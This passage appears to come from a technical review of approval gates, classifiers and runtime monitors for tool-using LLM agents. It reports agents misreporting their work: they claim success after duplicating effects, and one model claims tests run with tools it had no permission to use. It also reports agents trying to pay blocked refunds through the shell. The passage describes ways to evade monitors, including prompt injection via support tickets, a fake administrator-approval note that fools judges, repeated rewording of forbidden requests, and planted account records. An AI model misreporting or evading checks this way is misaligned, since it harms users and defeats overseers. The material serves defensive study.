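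Every run where the model combined the calls leaked, as expected from LangGraph's scheduling rule. With GPT-4o, 121 of 300 runs on LlamaIndex and 143 of 300 on LangGraph.js also leaked, again whenever the model combined the calls.

However, the 215 leaks don't show that approval prompts fail to hold the calls they are attached to, because Khan's workflow puts the consequential action beside the prompt. The models had combined one consequential call with harmless lookups. If the prompt guards that call, only the lookups can run during the pause. In a real deployment, the more dangerous turn contains two consequential calls, one of which has no prompt of its own.

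An attacker can make the triggering turn much more common, so a low rate in ordinary traffic is a poor guide to the rate under attack. Khan planted a refund instruction in a support ticket, and GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs. Llama did so in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. Without the gate, all 121 refunds went out during the pause, but with it none did.

### How the choice of task drives the rate

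Khan wrote the ten tasks to give models opportunities to combine calls. For comparison, Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and recorded 431 turns with tool calls. Of these, 71 contained a consequential call, and none of the 71 also contained a harmless lookup. The models tended to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time. If the 71 turns were independent, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about 4% on the true rate at which turns with a consequential call also contain a harmless lookup.

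Nine of GPT-4o's 52 consequential turns did contain two or more writes, meaning calls that change data. Claude never combined writes.

Khan also wrote five tasks that each required two independent effects, such as deploying software and notifying a team. GPT-4o issued both effects together in all 500 runs. Because the tasks were chosen to have two such effects, this rate is not an estimate for ordinary work. In τ-bench's own solutions, 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two consequential writes, but a model might not request them in the same turn, since one may depend on the result of the other or the customer may have to confirm each one.

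Even within the ten original tasks, different tasks triggered the combination in different models. GPT-4o produced it on a clean-up task but never on a transfer task, and Claude did the reverse. So an average over someone else's tasks is a poor guide to a particular deployment. An operator can get a better estimate by counting the turns in the agent's own logs that have two or more effects.

The runtime can also prevent two effects from running together, however often the model outputs several tool calls in one turn. For example, the agent supplied with τ-bench executes only the first tool call in each turn.

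### Evidence from newer models

Most of Khan's models are well behind those available in December 2026. Newer studies show that models often combine calls, but they mainly measure searches and other tool use rather than consequential calls made alongside an approval prompt.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), GPT-5.4 issued three searches together in 77% of its search turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued two searches together in 82% of its search turns, though it combined calls in only 4% of Khan's runs. The same model can therefore combine calls rarely or often, depending on the task.

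Developers have a financial incentive to use more parallel calls. In *E-Bench* (2026), models that averaged at least four calls per turn used 0.44 million tokens per task, compared with 1.18 million for two models that made fewer calls at a time. *W&D* (2026) describes prompts that specify exactly how many calls a model should make in each turn, so a developer could raise that number by editing one instruction.

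*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) provides better evidence on duplicate effects. It tested nine recent models in 25,930 episodes with six simulated services, using a separate record of completed effects to check whether an agent had repeated one.

| Fault | Episodes with a duplicate, strongest models |
|---|---|
| The effect happens but the reply is lost, and the agent can look up the result | 0.5% |
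| The request times out but takes effect later | 56% |
| The network delivers the request twice | 74% |

Weaker models caused duplicates in 18% of episodes with the first kind of fault, so a better model helps there, but it helps much less with the other two kinds. As in the crash experiments, a lookup can miss a request that is still on its way.

Li proves that, without an idempotency key, an agent that always completes the task after a lost request will also duplicate any request that is delayed long enough. Waiting before retrying prevents duplicates only if the service guarantees a maximum delay.

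When Li let every write accept an idempotency key, agents used the keys in 98% of episodes and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents also reported success in 90% of the episodes where they had duplicated an effect, so an agent's report is weak evidence that an effect happened only once.

### A proved gate can enforce an incomplete policy

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with and without a gate whose decision procedure the paper proves correct in Lean. The agents executed at least 33 calls forbidden by the formal policy when they ran without the gate, and none when they ran with it.

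A language model that judged the runs against the benchmark's full written policy found violations in 5.6% of episodes with the gate and 9.7% without it. Violations remain possible with the gate because the formal policy covers only the rules that a gate can enforce on tool calls. The judging model can also be wrong, and it was the same model that drove one of the five agents.

### The trade-off between false blocks and misses

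Many policies depend on a judgement that can't be made reliably with a formal rule, such as whether a refund request is fraudulent. A model might instead score each request as low, medium or high suspicion.

| Score | Share of legitimate requests | Share of fraudulent requests |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 5% |
| Medium | 15% | 25% |
| High | 5% | 70% |

If a company receives 10,000 requests a day and 100 are fraudulent, it can choose among these rules:

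| What the gate blocks | Legitimate refunds blocked | Fraudulent refunds paid |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 |
| High scores | 495 | 30 |
| High scores and a random 60% of medium scores | 1,386 | 15 |
| High and medium scores | 1,980 | 5 |
| Everything | 9,900 | 0 |

These rules lie on the *frontier*, which gives the lowest possible rate of false blocks for each rate of misses. Ray derives it from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. The best rule first blocks requests with the score that is most common among fraudulent requests relative to legitimate ones. The ratio of these two frequencies is 14 for high scores, about 1.7 for medium and 0.06 for low. Any rule that uses only these scores and misses at most 15% of fraud must block at least 14% of legitimate refunds. Better information about each request could improve this trade-off, but proving that payments wait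 for the verdict does not change it.

Anthropic faced this choice with its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic explains that in the agent's auto mode, model-based classifiers approve or block actions in place of the user. According to the blog gu-log (2026), Anthropic reported that the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of real tool calls and missed 6.6% of actions that went beyond what users wanted. The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% but missed 17%. The miss rates come from 52 examples, so the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

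People can be much worse than classifiers at catching dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the change from approval prompts to classifiers for several plans. Hyrax reports the company's comparison, in which human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 937. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even if every approval prompt had appeared before its command ran, the testers would have let the other 910 through. The comparison comes from the company that built the classifier, but the decline over a session is a good reason to ask for approval less often.

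Attackers can also make a judge less accurate. When Ray added a 16-token note claiming that an administrator had already approved the request, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. The results for the other three were inconclusive. Error rates measured on ordinary requests therefore don't apply when an attacker can write text that the judge reads.

### Blocking changes what the agent does next

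Ray uses an example like the following to prove that ungated recordings and the judge's scores can't always determine how a gated system will perform. Suppose two agents both propose a fraudulent refund. After a refusal, the first agent stops and the second tries to pay through the shell. In recordings made without a gate, the two agents look identical because neither was refused. With a gate, even if the judge is perfect, the gate has to intervene once for the first agent and twice for the second.

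Retries can also give the judge more chances to miss a violation. If a judge misses 5% of violations and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries ten wordings of a forbidden request has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting one approved. *OSGuard* (2026) limits an agent to three proposals from the same state, which would reduce the chance to about 14%. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a judge may reject every version of a request, or an agent may learn from the refusals how to get one approved.

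Ray reran a small agent on 949 AgentDojo episodes under each of three conditions.

| Condition | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 45 | – | 25.4% |
| Gate with the stricter judge | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |
| Gate with the more lenient judge | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |

In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, the stricter gate prevented 34 attacks, but five others succeeded only with the gate in place. The more lenient gate prevented 29, and 22 others succeeded only with it in place. Ray takes the new attacks as proof that blocking changed the agents' behaviour. That follows only if the agent would otherwise act identically in both runs. If its output varies by chance, repeated runs without the gate would show how many of the differences are due to that variation.

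The message that the gate returns after a refusal also affects how many tasks agents complete. In the τ²-bench runs by Sankar and colleagues, agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a gate and 68.9% when the message stated only that the call had not run. When the message also included the violated rule and a hint, they completed 70.9%, and the number of actions they recovered after a refusal rose from 34 to 48. The added feedback helped the four smaller models, but the largest one completed fewer tasks with it (71.2% instead of 75.9%).

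On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the same gate reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. The success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the researchers had given the agents no permission to change anything. It didn't fall on the telecom tasks, which need no changes.

An agent can also get stuck after a refusal because its earlier actions have ruled out the permitted ways to finish the task. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by checking a complete plan before the first tool call. A monitor still checks each call, and when it blocks one, the plan provides another way to proceed. Across 207 tasks and four models, the agents never violated the formal specifications, and they completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as the best alternative.

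### What monitors found in recorded attacks

Recorded runs are still useful for testing whether a rule detects known attacks. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recordings from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of attacks built from individually harmless steps. They used five temporal rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action, such as a deletion or a payment.

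| Recordings | Runs flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

If one run in 100 were an attack, these AgentDojo rates would produce about 41 false alarms for every attack caught. That ratio could be acceptable for choosing which runs to review, but not for blocking actions.

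The false alarms come largely from the recordings. Each AgentDojo run contains a single message from the user, who can therefore never approve a proposed action, so the rule "a payment needs an earlier approval" flags every payment. On the banking tasks, the five rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of legitimate runs. Two other monitors gave the same results on STAC, so a faulty monitor is unlikely to be the cause.

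A more specific rule flagged a payment only if the recipient had never appeared in earlier account data. On banking tasks, it had a lower false alarm rate than the general payment rule (24% versus 44%) but also a lower detection rate (70.0% versus 79.2%). An attacker could defeat it by planting one line that looked like an account record, which made the rule miss 94% of the payments it had previously flagged. Kekatos and colleagues stopped this attack by trusting a recipient only if the name came from a lookup the agent had made. This change did not affect the detection or false alarm rates.

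A rule's first alarm came before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks. A gate might have stopped those attacks early, but the researchers didn't rerun any agents, so the recordings don't show what the agents would have tried next.

### Bugs that need both a model and a runtime

A runtime can work for months, then fail when a model produces a reply that its developers didn't expect. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies bugs that appear only when a runtime mishandles a particular model behaviour. The researchers read 3,037 actively discussed issues from Codex, Gemini CLI, LangChain and CrewAI and found 255 such bugs, or 8.4%. That percentage is a share of selected reports, so it doesn't measure how often agents fail.

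| What the user saw | Bugs |
|---|---|
| A wrong result with no error or warning | 108 |
| A crash | 71 |
| An error message in place of the normal output | 34 |
| The same action repeated without progress | 33 |
| An agent that stopped responding | 9 |

In one Codex report, a command timed out and the runtime killed its main process, but Codex kept waiting for a child process that was still running. The model had done nothing unusual. In another report, the model claimed to have tested a web page with tools it had no permission to use. The runtime had no record of the calls, so the user could discover the false claim only by comparing the answer with the log.

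The same model behaviour can have different consequences in different runtimes. When models supplied unexpected tool arguments, 11 of the 12 resulting bugs in LangChain were crashes, while 13 of the 29 in Gemini CLI were repeated attempts.

Developers don't always agree that the runtime is the right place for a fix. They merged a change to the runtime for 62 of the 255 bugs and attributed 39 to the model. For the rest, they left the location of the fix unclear or did not respond. One user reported that Codex had overwritten their edits and suggested checking the file's version before applying a change. An OpenAI developer replied that the company had tried this and that the problem needed a fix in the model. Better training may make such overwrites rarer, but only a version check made in the same step as the write would prevent them regardless of the model's output.
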